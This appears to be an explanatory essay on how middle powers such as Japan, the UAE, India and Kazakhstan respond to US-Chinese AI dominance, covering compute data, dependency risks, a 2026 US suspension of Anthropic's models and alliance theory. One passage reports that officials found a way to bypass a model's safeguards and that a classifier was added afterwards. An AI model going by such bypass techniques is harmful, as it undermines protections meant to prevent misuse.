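# Middle powers in the AI competition between the United States and China

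## The two leading AI powers and the states behind them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. In 2026 companies in the United States build the strongest of these systems, followed by companies in China. Almost everyone else buys, rents or downloads what those companies make. Middle powers are the other countries with real economic or technical weight, among them Japan, South Korea, India, France, Germany, Britain, Canada and the richer Gulf monarchies. Their governments expect AI to change their economies and armed forces, but they do not control the technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US government temporarily cut off foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic.

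Some middle powers have sided with either the United States or China. Others deal with both, or control a part of the chip supply chain that the two leaders need. Some researchers want middle powers to build a frontier model together. How much any of these approaches can achieve depends first on how much such a model costs and how far behind the middle powers start.

### What it takes to build a frontier model

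A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts step by step. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across much of the public internet. They then train it on examples written by experts and on tasks whose results a person or a program can grade. Training runs on tens of thousands or more specialised chips, wired together to act as one machine. People in the field call this computing power compute and often measure it in equivalents of the H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia.

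Computing equipment, mainly chips, makes up about 80% of the capital cost of a data centre, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Chips cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour help a country little. Building quickly matters much more. In the study's financial model, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life and loses about $550 million of that for every year of delay, more than it would lose if electricity doubled in price. Getting from project approval to running chips takes roughly 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The study calls these estimates highly uncertain, and the Emirati figure leaves out the recent war between the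 United States and Iran. Most of the waiting is for power. The largest planned sites will draw several gigawatts, and a typical nuclear plant produces about one.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), projects the cost of training a leading model. It starts from about $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and assumes that the cost keeps growing 2.4 times a year, as it has in the past. On that basis, a leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, when the cluster of chips to run it on would cost over $20 billion. These figures exclude salaries and cover only one run, while developers also pay for experiments and failed runs and must train again for each new generation. Other forecasts differ widely. The head of Anthropic, for example, expected runs to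 cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026.

Training is a fixed cost, the same whether ten thousand people use the model or a billion, while the cost of running the model grows with use because every answer takes up chip time. If a country of 18 million people, about the size of the Netherlands, paid for the $6.6 billion training run alone, it would spend about $370 per person. Spread over the European Union's 450 million people, the same run would cost about $15 per person. The cost of running the model for each Dutch user would not change. Abecassis and colleagues base their case for a joint frontier project on partners' ability to divide the training bill. The same arithmetic favours the companies already in front, which can spread their training costs over users in every country.

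Researchers are the scarce input that money buys least reliably. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, Abecassis and colleagues count 87 who work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. A Canadian on the list who has spent fifteen years at a laboratory in California would count among the 87, so the figure includes people whom middle powers might persuade to return and is a poor measure of how many they employ.

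### The gap in numbers

Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. It first listed the large clusters of AI chips it could identify, and the Oxford memo takes its numbers from that list. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* now also includes estimates from customs records, published in October 2026. This method works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) reported from Taipei in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. For data on money and models, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) draws on Stanford's annual AI Index and the South Korean science ministry.

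| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute in known clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | EU about 5% | Epoch AI; Abecassis and colleagues for the EU |
| Known clusters, in H100 equivalents | October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 231,000 | G7 without the US: 79,000 | Abecassis and colleagues |
| Share of AI compute delivered since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | the remainder, about 18% | Epoch AI |
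| Share of newly acquired compute | first half of 2026 | 78% | – | – | 何 |
| Private AI investment | 2025 | about $286 billion | $12.4 billion | – | Brookings |
| Notable models | 2025 | 59 | 35 | South Korea 8 | Brookings |

The H100 counts in the second row are useful only for ratios. They total 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million. The counts come from a list of identified clusters, which misses most chips, especially in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound.

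Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Rough arithmetic on those numbers puts China's share of the world's compute at a sixth at most. Chinese production will not close the gap soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

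The 18% that went to neither leader is larger than China's share, but the rest of the world is rarely described as an AI power. One reason is that this share is divided among dozens of governments. Another is that American companies own some of the chips in other countries. Five of these companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can tax and inspect a Microsoft data centre on its soil, but this doesn't give it control of the models inside, and it still depends on foreign suppliers for new chips. They also report that all the major AI data centres on public record in Europe seem to hold less compute together than a single Amazon site in Indiana, and they found no large operating concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

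The investment row makes China look weaker than it is, because the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. Abecassis and colleagues put Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at nearly $100 billion, against more than $300 billion by American companies, a ratio of about three to one rather than twenty-three to one. Middle powers have no comparable uncounted money. Brookings expects the same five American companies to make over $700 billion of capital investments in 2026. In July the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money, and hopes to attract €20 billion more from investors. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a country that buys the same quantity every year falls behind.

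### Which states are middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues classify states by size, using "AI bridge powers" for those that have talent, data and compute of their own but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) focuses instead on behaviour, addressing states whose AI ambitions "fall short of global hegemony but are resistant to pure capitulation".

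A third way is to look at a country's place in the supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity, and record which ones a country's firms supply and which ones it hosts on its territory. These counts can differ widely. For example, Swiss firms supply nine elements but Switzerland hosts only one, whereas Vietnam hosts four and its firms supply one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither supplying nor hosting an element gives a government control by itself.

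Taiwan and the UAE are hard to classify under these definitions. Taiwan has 23 million people and no frontier model, but one Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip. It ranks near the top by its role in the supply chain but fits the definition by behaviour poorly, because it can hardly threaten to align with China, which claims the island. The UAE has used its capital, energy and fast construction to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data centre programme led by OpenAI. Chatham House presents this as a bargain made from a position of strength, in which the UAE gave up the hope of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access. But if a state can do that and still count as resisting capitulation, the definition by behaviour excludes almost no state that has a plan.

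India easily meets the test of size, but its place in the supply chain is less clear. Indian policy documents name eight elements under talent, and Liu and Turobov warn that a country can name an element without having it. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) uses India and the UAE as evidence that most nations cannot achieve complete AI sovereignty. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes India and the Gulf states as a growing source of AI technology for poorer countries, which means that other countries are coming to depend on some middle powers.

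Unlike Taiwan, Kazakhstan, a country of 21 million people, makes none of the core technology. Both its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models build on parameters that Meta published, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Yet it is the only country that belongs to both Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up with Kazakhstan and 27 other founding members. Kazakhstan joined both within three weeks in the summer of 2026.

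The European Union outweighs all of these on paper, but its members compete over where data centres go and whose company leads, and France at first opposed joining Pax Silica. It makes sense to call the Union a middle power when its members act together.

Weight is the criterion that best fits these cases, as long as it includes technical weight like Taiwan's. By that criterion, Kazakhstan falls just short of being a middle power, even if it behaves like one.

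### Balancers, swing states and third poles

Much writing on the subject does not distinguish clearly between these terms. A balancer builds up its strength, or allies with others, against the state that it finds most powerful or most threatening. A swing state is one whose choice of side changes what one of the two leaders can achieve. A third pole is a state or coalition that can build frontier AI without the consent of the United States or China.

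A country can fill one of these roles without filling the others. The UAE is a plausible swing state because it can bring large data centres into service as fast as anyone, and Washington would rather have them on its own side. But it uses American chips and does not balance against any country. The label is more doubtful for Kazakhstan. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, speaks of "swing countries" between the blocs in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press story with Kazakhstan as its main example. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, but the site it is building for 100,000 Nvidia processors would add only a few per cent to the world's compute, even if each processor counts as several H100s. Losing Kazakhstan would therefore annoy either leading power but not stop it.

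The hard part of being a third pole is getting American consent. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that sufficient compute means, in practice, American-made processors, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. A partnership of middle powers could therefore match the best American model and still depend on Washington for its processors. China has had to build without American consent for several years, and the Huawei and smuggling figures give an idea of how difficult that is. A third pole would not have to be a balancer, since a group of European and Asian democracies could train its own model and keep all its American alliances.

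### Four courses

Chatham House sets out four courses for a middle power.

One option for a middle power is to specialise by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with the machines that print advanced chips and Taiwan has with the chips themselves. The country must guess correctly which part will matter in ten years, and then be willing to hold on to it. Britain let Google buy the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

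A middle power can align with either the United States or China, committing to that country's technology in return for access and investment. This is quick and comparatively cheap, but the middle power has little recourse if its partner's priorities change, and it loses the other country's technology and markets.

Pooling, which Chatham House calls sharing, means joint data centres, research, regulation and bargaining, with the European Union as the most developed example. In the Oxford memo, Abecassis and colleagues think that a partnership can reach the frontier, but Chatham House says the Union will not become a frontier leader. It values pooling as a defence, because a member of a group is harder to isolate or coerce. Brookings is closer to Chatham House. It wants shared training runs and guaranteed public orders, mainly for AI in industry and infrastructure, and no attempt to match the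 leaders in every area.

The last option is to hedge by combining systems from several suppliers, so that the country does not depend on any single one. This requires skilled engineers and strict purchasing rules, and it can make every supplier suspicious. Chatham House offers Japan and Singapore as models, but Japan is an odd choice. By the institute's own account, it combines American chips and cloud services with Japanese firms and language models, which spreads commercial risk but does nothing to maintain ties with China. Kazakhstan is the better example of hedging in the usual political sense of keeping ties with both rivals as insurance against either.

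Governments can combine these approaches, and most do. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* argues that the best choice depends on how fast the frontier moves and on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the premium is small, a government can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and spend its money on putting it to use. If the premium is large and progress is fast, the leaders have both the means and the motive to ration access, and a government's best protection is to have something they cannot do without. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think such leverage is worth having in almost any future, though few states have much of it today.

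## What a country risks by depending on foreign AI

Most middle powers will keep using foreign AI whatever else they try. A bank or ministry that builds its work around an American model usually sends every request to computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer, or the government it answers to, can change the terms at any time.

### How a supplier can use a customer's dependence

The most direct step is to switch the service off, and a private company can do that as well as a government. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones loaded with explosives lost their connection on the way to Russian warships in Crimea and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service in the area. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) notes that Ukraine had no way to make him change his mind.

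Delay is less visible. In his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expects it to become normal. He thinks a new model will go first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies that defend against its misuse, then to firms that pass background checks. Everyone else will get a chatbot or coding tool with built-in limits, and will get full use of the model only once the next one has begun the same staged release. Developers have their own reasons to delay access, since they fear misuse, are short of chips, and want to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. American intelligence agencies may also want to know which software flaws a new model can find before anyone repairs them.

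The shortage of chips affects price too. One more user of Microsoft's office software costs Microsoft almost nothing, so a large foreign market has bargaining power. It has less with the developer of a frontier model, because each answer takes up chips that the developer could use for someone else. Last year's capabilities get cheap quickly, but Leicht observes that the newest ones have been getting more expensive. He also expects Washington to trade access to models for concessions on other matters, as it has used intelligence sharing as leverage in trade talks.

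A country that uses foreign AI also risks exposing its data. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a leading state could copy sensitive data that foreigners exchange with its models. Anthropic already keeps the data of customers who use its model Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. The purpose is reasonable, but a foreign ministry using Fable still leaves a month of its queries with an American company. If a tax office accepts such terms, citizens cannot opt out the way a private firm can by changing supplier.

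### The suspension of June 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The first list of approved users included no company or government outside the United States. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* says that when Anthropic proposed widening the list, Washington objected, citing security and scarce compute. By late May, a handful of American firms had been the model's only users for about two months.

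On 2 June Anthropic extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The same day, the White House published an executive order that gives the US government an exclusive look at the most capable models before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the order calls this preview voluntary, but that the threshold for including a model is classified.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version for the general public, on 9 June. Three days later, it received an export control directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, as Graylin and Rosenwasser explain in Lawfare, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its older models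 stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that someone had shown the government a technique that consisted largely of asking Fable to read a codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

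The administration also restricted OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe this in one place as barring a public release and in another as apparently pressuring the company to limit access. The difference matters to foreign customers because informal pressure leaves no order to challenge in court.

European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian while Anthropic's models were offline. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive. The Commerce Department lifted its controls at the end of June, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Anthropic had meanwhile added a classifier to screen for attempts to exploit the model (Kanchwala 2026, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The government also dropped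 the limits on OpenAI.

The suspension lasted nineteen days, and nobody seems to have aimed it at allies. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes allies as collateral damage in a domestic dispute, in which officials used export controls as the strongest tool available at short notice and did not seriously consider the effect abroad. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Washington will use AI to coerce its friends, but good evidence that they can lose access without having done anything and that promises from companies offer little protection. After the American tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft told European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend service. Anthropic disagreed with the order it received but complied within hours, and a lawsuit would probably have lasted longer than the suspension.

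Customers who could switch to an older model lost only what the newest one added. How much a country loses this way depends on how fast the technology is improving.

### What a constant lag costs

In an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a week after the directive, Leicht argued that a fixed delay does more harm as progress speeds up. If American AI discovers a better material a few months before Europeans do, but any factory needs 24 months to start making it, the head start matters little. As companies automate design, testing and production, that preparation time shrinks. The leader's product is then always a few months better, and the leader uses what it learns from selling it to improve the next version.

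Leicht gives no figures, but the basic effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the value a country gets from AI grows by a fraction *g* each year, and a follower gets everything *L* years after the leader. The leader's advantage is (1 + *g*)^*L* − 1. With a six-month lag (*L* = 0.5), the advantage is √1.1 − 1, or about 5%, if value grows 10% a year, and √2 − 1, or about 41%, if value doubles every year.

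| Growth in value per year | Leader's advantage, two-month lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% (doubling) | 12% | 41% | 100% |
| 300% (quadrupling) | 26% | 100% | 300% |

Under this formula, the leader's percentage advantage stays constant if growth is steady. For example, if value doubles every year for both the leader and a follower six months behind, the leader stays 41% ahead. For the percentage gap to widen, as the argument requires, growth must keep accelerating or the lag must lengthen.

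RAND, an American research institute, has modelled how a lead in AI could become practically permanent. Its model compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware and capital they have built up. In some simulations, the best AI speeds up the development of better AI, while in others, wide use earns money for further investment. Either process can produce such a lead, although RAND stresses that many of the key factors are uncertain. The second matters for middle powers because a country can fall behind by adopting AI slowly, as well as by lacking a frontier model.

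### Adoption and open models

Four months before the suspension, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) centred its advice to middle powers on adoption. It argued that they were never going to win the race to build frontier AI, but could compete and even lead in fitting it into their economies and governments. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (Wired-Gov, 2026) makes a similar argument about Britain and Canada. It considers a model close to the frontier good enough for most uses, such as manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, if people build it into their work at scale. It makes an exception for some military uses, where milliseconds could matter.

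By the same rough arithmetic, a follower six months behind can match the leader if it gets more out of each model. If the value of AI grows 10% a year, the follower has to use it about 5% better, which a well-run country could plausibly do. If the value doubles every year, the follower has to use every generation 41% better than the leader does, which is hard to believe of countries that adopt technology more slowly than the United States.

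Averages also hide the areas where people compete directly through their AI. A hospital with last year's model still treats its patients better than it did before, but a bank defending its network with last year's model may be worse off than before if the attackers have this year's. Leicht says the same applies to cyber operations generally, financial trading and some large-scale services, where how good a model needs to be depends on the opponent's AI. The adoption-first view is therefore weaker for security than for most of the civilian economy.

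Depending on foreign AI also assumes that access will continue. The first open question Leicht and Ball list is which arrangements could guarantee a supply of imported frontier AI. A country that adopts AI well has more to lose if that supply stops. Forethought, a research group, sees an advantage in heavy use abroad because it makes cutting customers off costly for AI companies. That would restrain a company, but in June a government ordered the cutoff, and American customers lost access to the models too.

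Open-weight models partly reduce this dependence, because a country that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Abecassis and colleagues put their lag behind closed models at more than six months in one part of the Oxford memo and at three months, for some models and certain capabilities, in another. RUSI finds that the gap is narrowing on tests of cyber skills, though closed models are still better at the hardest tasks in exploiting flaws.

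Some economists think a small gap will last. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* predicts that competition between models will stay intense, so most of the profit will go to hardware makers and to the firms that put AI to work. A shared open model one or two steps behind would then be enough to keep the market competitive. Caffarra's *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) ridicules the idea that frontier models are the source of all value and that Europe must beg for access to them.

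A country that relies on a small gap between open models and the leading ones does not control whether the gap stays small. Followers have less money for chips, American developers are trying to stop distillation, and Leicht sees signs that Chinese companies are giving up open release. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose publication once open models could help someone build weapons. In the full interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht also doubts that Washington would tolerate an open model that stayed four months behind, because American companies would have only those four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

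### Dependency, weakness and four scenarios

According to Abecassis and colleagues, a state that adopts American or Chinese AI systems becomes dependent and exposes itself to cut-offs, poor terms and loss of data, but one that limits its use of them becomes weak as others use AI to pull ahead in productivity, science and military operations.

Leicht describes how the second outcome could come about. A government keeps foreign AI out of one industry to protect a domestic supplier. Companies that buy from that industry then pay more for worse products and need protection of their own, so protection spreads through the economy. Taiwan and South Korea once protected their industries and then returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. An ageing country that shuts out the best AI would be trying to return while the rest of the world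 grew faster than it did. Its exporters would still face cheaper competitors, and criminals with better tools would still target its networks.

The dilemma holds only if the best systems remain far more useful than the alternatives, middle powers cannot build such systems alone, and the leading states are willing to exploit their position. The first premise is the most doubtful, for the reasons Silicon Continent gives. The second is fairly safe because frontier training costs so much. On the third, the suspension showed that Washington can cut allies off and may not consider them when it does, but it did not show a willingness to exploit them. The choice is also less stark than the memo suggests, since a government can use a foreign model for most work and keep an open one ready for essential services. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that middle powers should build a frontier model together,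 but that follows only if all three premises hold.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy treat the first premise as an open question. They describe four scenarios, based on the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group has systems that nobody can easily copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies limit who may use the best models. Allies may win some access for their government agencies, but their public will not get it. Leverage over the supply chain is most valuable in this scenario.

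The names of the other scenarios suggest how the strategy changes. Tiered Access fits a large premium with slow progress, where a government has time to negotiate for a better tier. Transform or Die fits a small premium with fast progress, where almost every country can get powerful AI and those that reorganise their companies and public services too slowly lose out. Adopt for Advantage fits a small premium with slow progress, where a country gains by using cheap models well and has little reason to pay for its own.

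These scenarios are not equally likely. As the three Carnegie researchers acknowledge, progress that depends on huge amounts of compute may both be fast and favour the leader, which would lead to Chokepoint World, where dependence is most dangerous. Taiwan's hold on chipmaking goes back to investments in the early 1980s. Because leverage takes so long to build, a government that waits to see which scenario arrives will probably be too late to acquire it.

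## Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

Political scientists have argued for decades about how weaker states choose sides. Most of that argument concerns military alliances. A country can hardly promise to defend both sides in a war, but a ministry can buy AI from an American and a Chinese company in the same week. The theories still give different predictions about which supplier a government will pick, and events can provide evidence against them.

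### Power, threat and profit

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. With nobody to protect them, states fear whichever state is strongest. "Secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side", Waltz wrote. This is called balancing, while joining the stronger side is called bandwagoning. Waltz added the condition that the weaker coalition can become strong enough to deter an attack.

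The United States is far ahead in AI compute, so Waltz's theory implies that middle powers should drift towards China or towards one another. Japan, for one, has not drifted towards China. A defender of Waltz can reply that states join the weaker side only when its coalition is strong enough, and that China is still too far behind to anchor one, but then the theory predicts very little until the gap closes.

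Cold War alliances did not fit the theory well either. Walt (1988) pointed out in *Testing theories of alliance formation* that in 1950 the United States produced about 40% of gross world product and the Soviet Union 13.5%. Yet so many countries sided with the Americans that their bloc outproduced the Soviet one by more than three to one. Walt concluded that states balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the most powerful. In his account, threat depends on power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions.

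One of Walt's cases is Iran in 1946. Soviet troops had stayed after the war, and a rebel government held the province of Azerbaijan. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation and invited three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. In October he dismissed them, although Washington had so far promised him no concrete help. The nearby Soviet threat seems to have mattered more than the reliability of a distant ally. By the same reasoning, Japan and Taiwan would choose American AI even if they disliked depending on it. They would reconsider if Washington began to look hostile, regardless of any change in the balance of chips. The suspension of June 2026 is a weak test of this prediction, because it was not aimed at allies.

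Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt had found mostly balancing because he had studied only states under threat. A state that faces no threat may also take sides, often for gain. In 1805, for example, Napoleon promised to add to the power and splendour of Bavaria's ruling house, and Bavaria supplied him with 20,000 troops. Other states join what they take to be the wave of the future. Schweller thinks Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, won the Soviet Union more followers than its military pressure did.

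Schweller measures a state's interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is how much it would sacrifice to gain more and *y* is how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. If the result is negative, the state is satisfied and joins the defenders of the existing order, even when the defenders are the stronger side. If it is positive, the state is drawn to a rising challenger. The UAE's place in Stargate looks like bandwagoning for profit, though the UAE is joining the established leader, the United States, rather than a rising challenger. A state that bandwagons for profit has to judge correctly which side will win, which Mussolini failed to do when he joined Germany in 1940.

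Countries that neither Washington nor Beijing threatens, such as Brazil, are the best test of Walt's theory against Schweller's. Walt's theory doesn't predict what they will do, whereas Schweller's implies that they will take the better offer.

States can also balance by building up their own strength. *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015) found that over the past two centuries great powers typically avoided balancing through alliances, but consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances. China's effort to make its own AI chips fits that pattern. The finding may not apply to middle powers, because few of them could pay for a frontier model alone.

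### Abandonment and entrapment

A state that chooses a partner then faces what Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, called the alliance security dilemma. It risks abandonment, in which the ally fails to help when it matters, and entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A firm commitment reassures the ally and makes it less likely to leave, but also closes off alternatives and gives away bargaining power.

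How a state manages an alliance depends on which ally needs the other more. Before the First World War, France depended on Russia more than Russia depended on France, so France strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. Britain needed France more than France needed Britain, so France got a firmer commitment from the British.

For a customer of American AI, abandonment would mean losing access. Entrapment might mean having to stop selling machinery to China to keep that access, or hosting data centres that become targets in a war over Taiwan. Snyder's account implies that the most dependent customers will concede the most. But Snyder thought the dilemma was milder with two superpowers, because the United States had its own reasons to keep Western Europe out of Soviet control. Washington has a similar reason to keep Japan from depending on Chinese AI. This makes deliberate abandonment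 less likely, though it did not prevent an accidental cut-off.

The stronger partner in an alliance can usually protect itself better than the weaker one. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an ally emboldened by an American commitment dragged the United States into a war. When Washington expected that risk, it attached conditions to the alliance. A country that rents its AI from an American company can rarely set conditions of its own.

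### Resisting without choosing sides

States can resist a stronger power without forming an alliance against it. *Soft Balancing against the United States* (Pape 2005) described how major powers used international institutions, economic measures and diplomacy to delay or frustrate American policy without challenging American military strength. Pape expected this soft balancing to turn into hard balancing if Washington kept using force aggressively. *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (Paul 2005) listed the second-tier powers that might one day balance against the United States: China, Russia, France, Britain, Germany, India and Japan. Five of these seven are now middle powers in AI.

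A government could practise soft balancing against the United States in AI by buying American models while its regulators, courts and public tenders make it harder for American companies to do business. The motive can be hard to establish, since a privacy rule that burdens Google may exist because voters care about privacy. Some scholars doubted in 2005 that soft balancing was happening at all, and the same doubt applies to AI policy unless a rule clearly responds to something the US government did.

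Hedging is even more ambiguous than balancing or bandwagoning. Evelyn Goh (2005) described it as a middle position that spares a state from choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers* (Kuik 2008), a study of how Malaysia and Singapore responded to a stronger China, uses the term for behaviour that fits neither balancing nor bandwagoning. Kuik's account overlaps with Goh's but specifies that a hedger combines policies that maximise returns with others that prepare for trouble, each meant to offset the other. For example, a state might trade heavily with China and train with the American navy.

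In AI, hedging would mean running most public services on the best American model while keeping a Chinese open-weight model in reserve, with enough local chips to run it. Buying from two American companies would not protect a government if Washington ordered them to cut off service. Scholars have also come to use the term "hedging" very loosely, applying it to nearly every state in the Asia-Pacific, including Australia and Japan, both treaty allies of the United States. The term is useful only if some governments do not count as hedging.

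| Theory | Expected choice of AI supplier | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | The weaker leader, or a joint effort with other followers | Capable states keep joining the stronger leader after a workable alternative appears |
| Balance of threat | Whichever supplier looks less dangerous, even if its AI is worse | A state with alternatives relies more on a supplier that has threatened it |
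| Bandwagoning for profit | The best offer, or the side that seems to be winning | Governments that face no threat turn down the richer offer |
| Alliance dilemma | The current supplier, with the largest concessions from the most dependent customers | The most dependent customers get the best terms |
| Soft balancing | The leader's AI, along with rules and institutions that restrain the leader | The rules burden all suppliers equally and came before the policy they supposedly resist |
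| Hedging | One main supplier and a working fallback | States that can afford a fallback give it up while the risk remains |

### What a hedge is worth

A simple rule shows when a fallback is worth paying for. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers. Let *p* be the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* the loss it would cause, *c* the share of that loss the hedge would prevent, *k* the yearly cost of the hedge and *r* the cost of any retaliation by a supplier who resents it. Hedging pays when

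*p* × *L* × *c* > *k* + *r*

With a 10% chance of a cut-off, a loss of 10% of GDP and half of that loss covered, the left side is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5% of GDP. A country with a $1 trillion economy should then be willing to spend up to $5 billion a year, provided nobody retaliates.

The result depends heavily on how long the cut-off lasts. If a full year without foreign AI would cost 10% of GDP and shorter interruptions cost proportionally less, a 19-day interruption, the length of the June 2026 suspension, would cost about 0.5% of GDP. The same hedge would then be worth only about $260 million a year. That could pay for standby servers running an open-weight model, but it is far less than a leading training run costs.

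The supplier can also retaliate by becoming more likely to cut the country off. In the first example, the country's expected loss is 1% of GDP a year without the hedge and 0.5% with it. If the hedge annoys the supplier enough to double the chance of a cut-off to 20%, the expected loss returns to 1% and the money spent on the hedge is wasted. A hedge that covers half the loss from a cut-off is therefore worth having only if it less than doubles the chance of one. Quiet preparations, such as storing model parameters and training engineers to use them, raise that chance less than a public partnership with the supplier's rival.

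How the United States and China react to hedging will depend on what they want from AI. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) considers what happens if both treat it mainly as a weapon. They would then share their best systems only with trusted partners, and a middle power would have to choose a side and prove that it can enforce export controls and protect model parameters from theft. Both would retaliate severely against countries that hedged. If they instead treat AI more like oil, a country with something to sell can buy from both.

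Leicht finds a mixed world the hardest, with Washington restricting access to the best models and Beijing distributing slightly weaker ones cheaply. A government that chooses the cheaper models saves money every year, but it may discover too late that its industry or army needed the restricted ones. Under the rule, it would have underestimated *L*.

### When a swing state has power

A state gains more from hedging when both the United States and China want its support. In 1954 the American game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index of this kind of power in voting, which measures how often a voter decides the result. The index considers every possible order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal, and a voter's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

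If three parties have weights of 45, 40 and 15, and a coalition needs more than half the total to win, any two of them can win together. The second party to join is therefore always pivotal. Each party is second in two of the six possible joining orders, so each has one third of the power, even though the largest has three times the weight of the smallest. If the weights are instead 52, 33 and 15, the first party can win alone and has all the power. The smallest party's share of power falls from one third to zero, although its weight is still 15.

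Snyder used similar reasoning to explain why a state might prefer the weaker side. If allies divide their gains by weight, the party with 15 gets 15/55, or 27%, by joining the party with 40, and 15/60, or 25%, by joining the party with 45. However, it has to be willing to join either side, because nobody needs to offer a country anything for its support when everyone knows which side it will join. The index treats all orders as equally likely and so overstates the power of a committed ally. Schweller distinguishes a balancer, which uses its position to keep two rivals evenly matched, from a kingmaker, which supports whichever side offers it the most.

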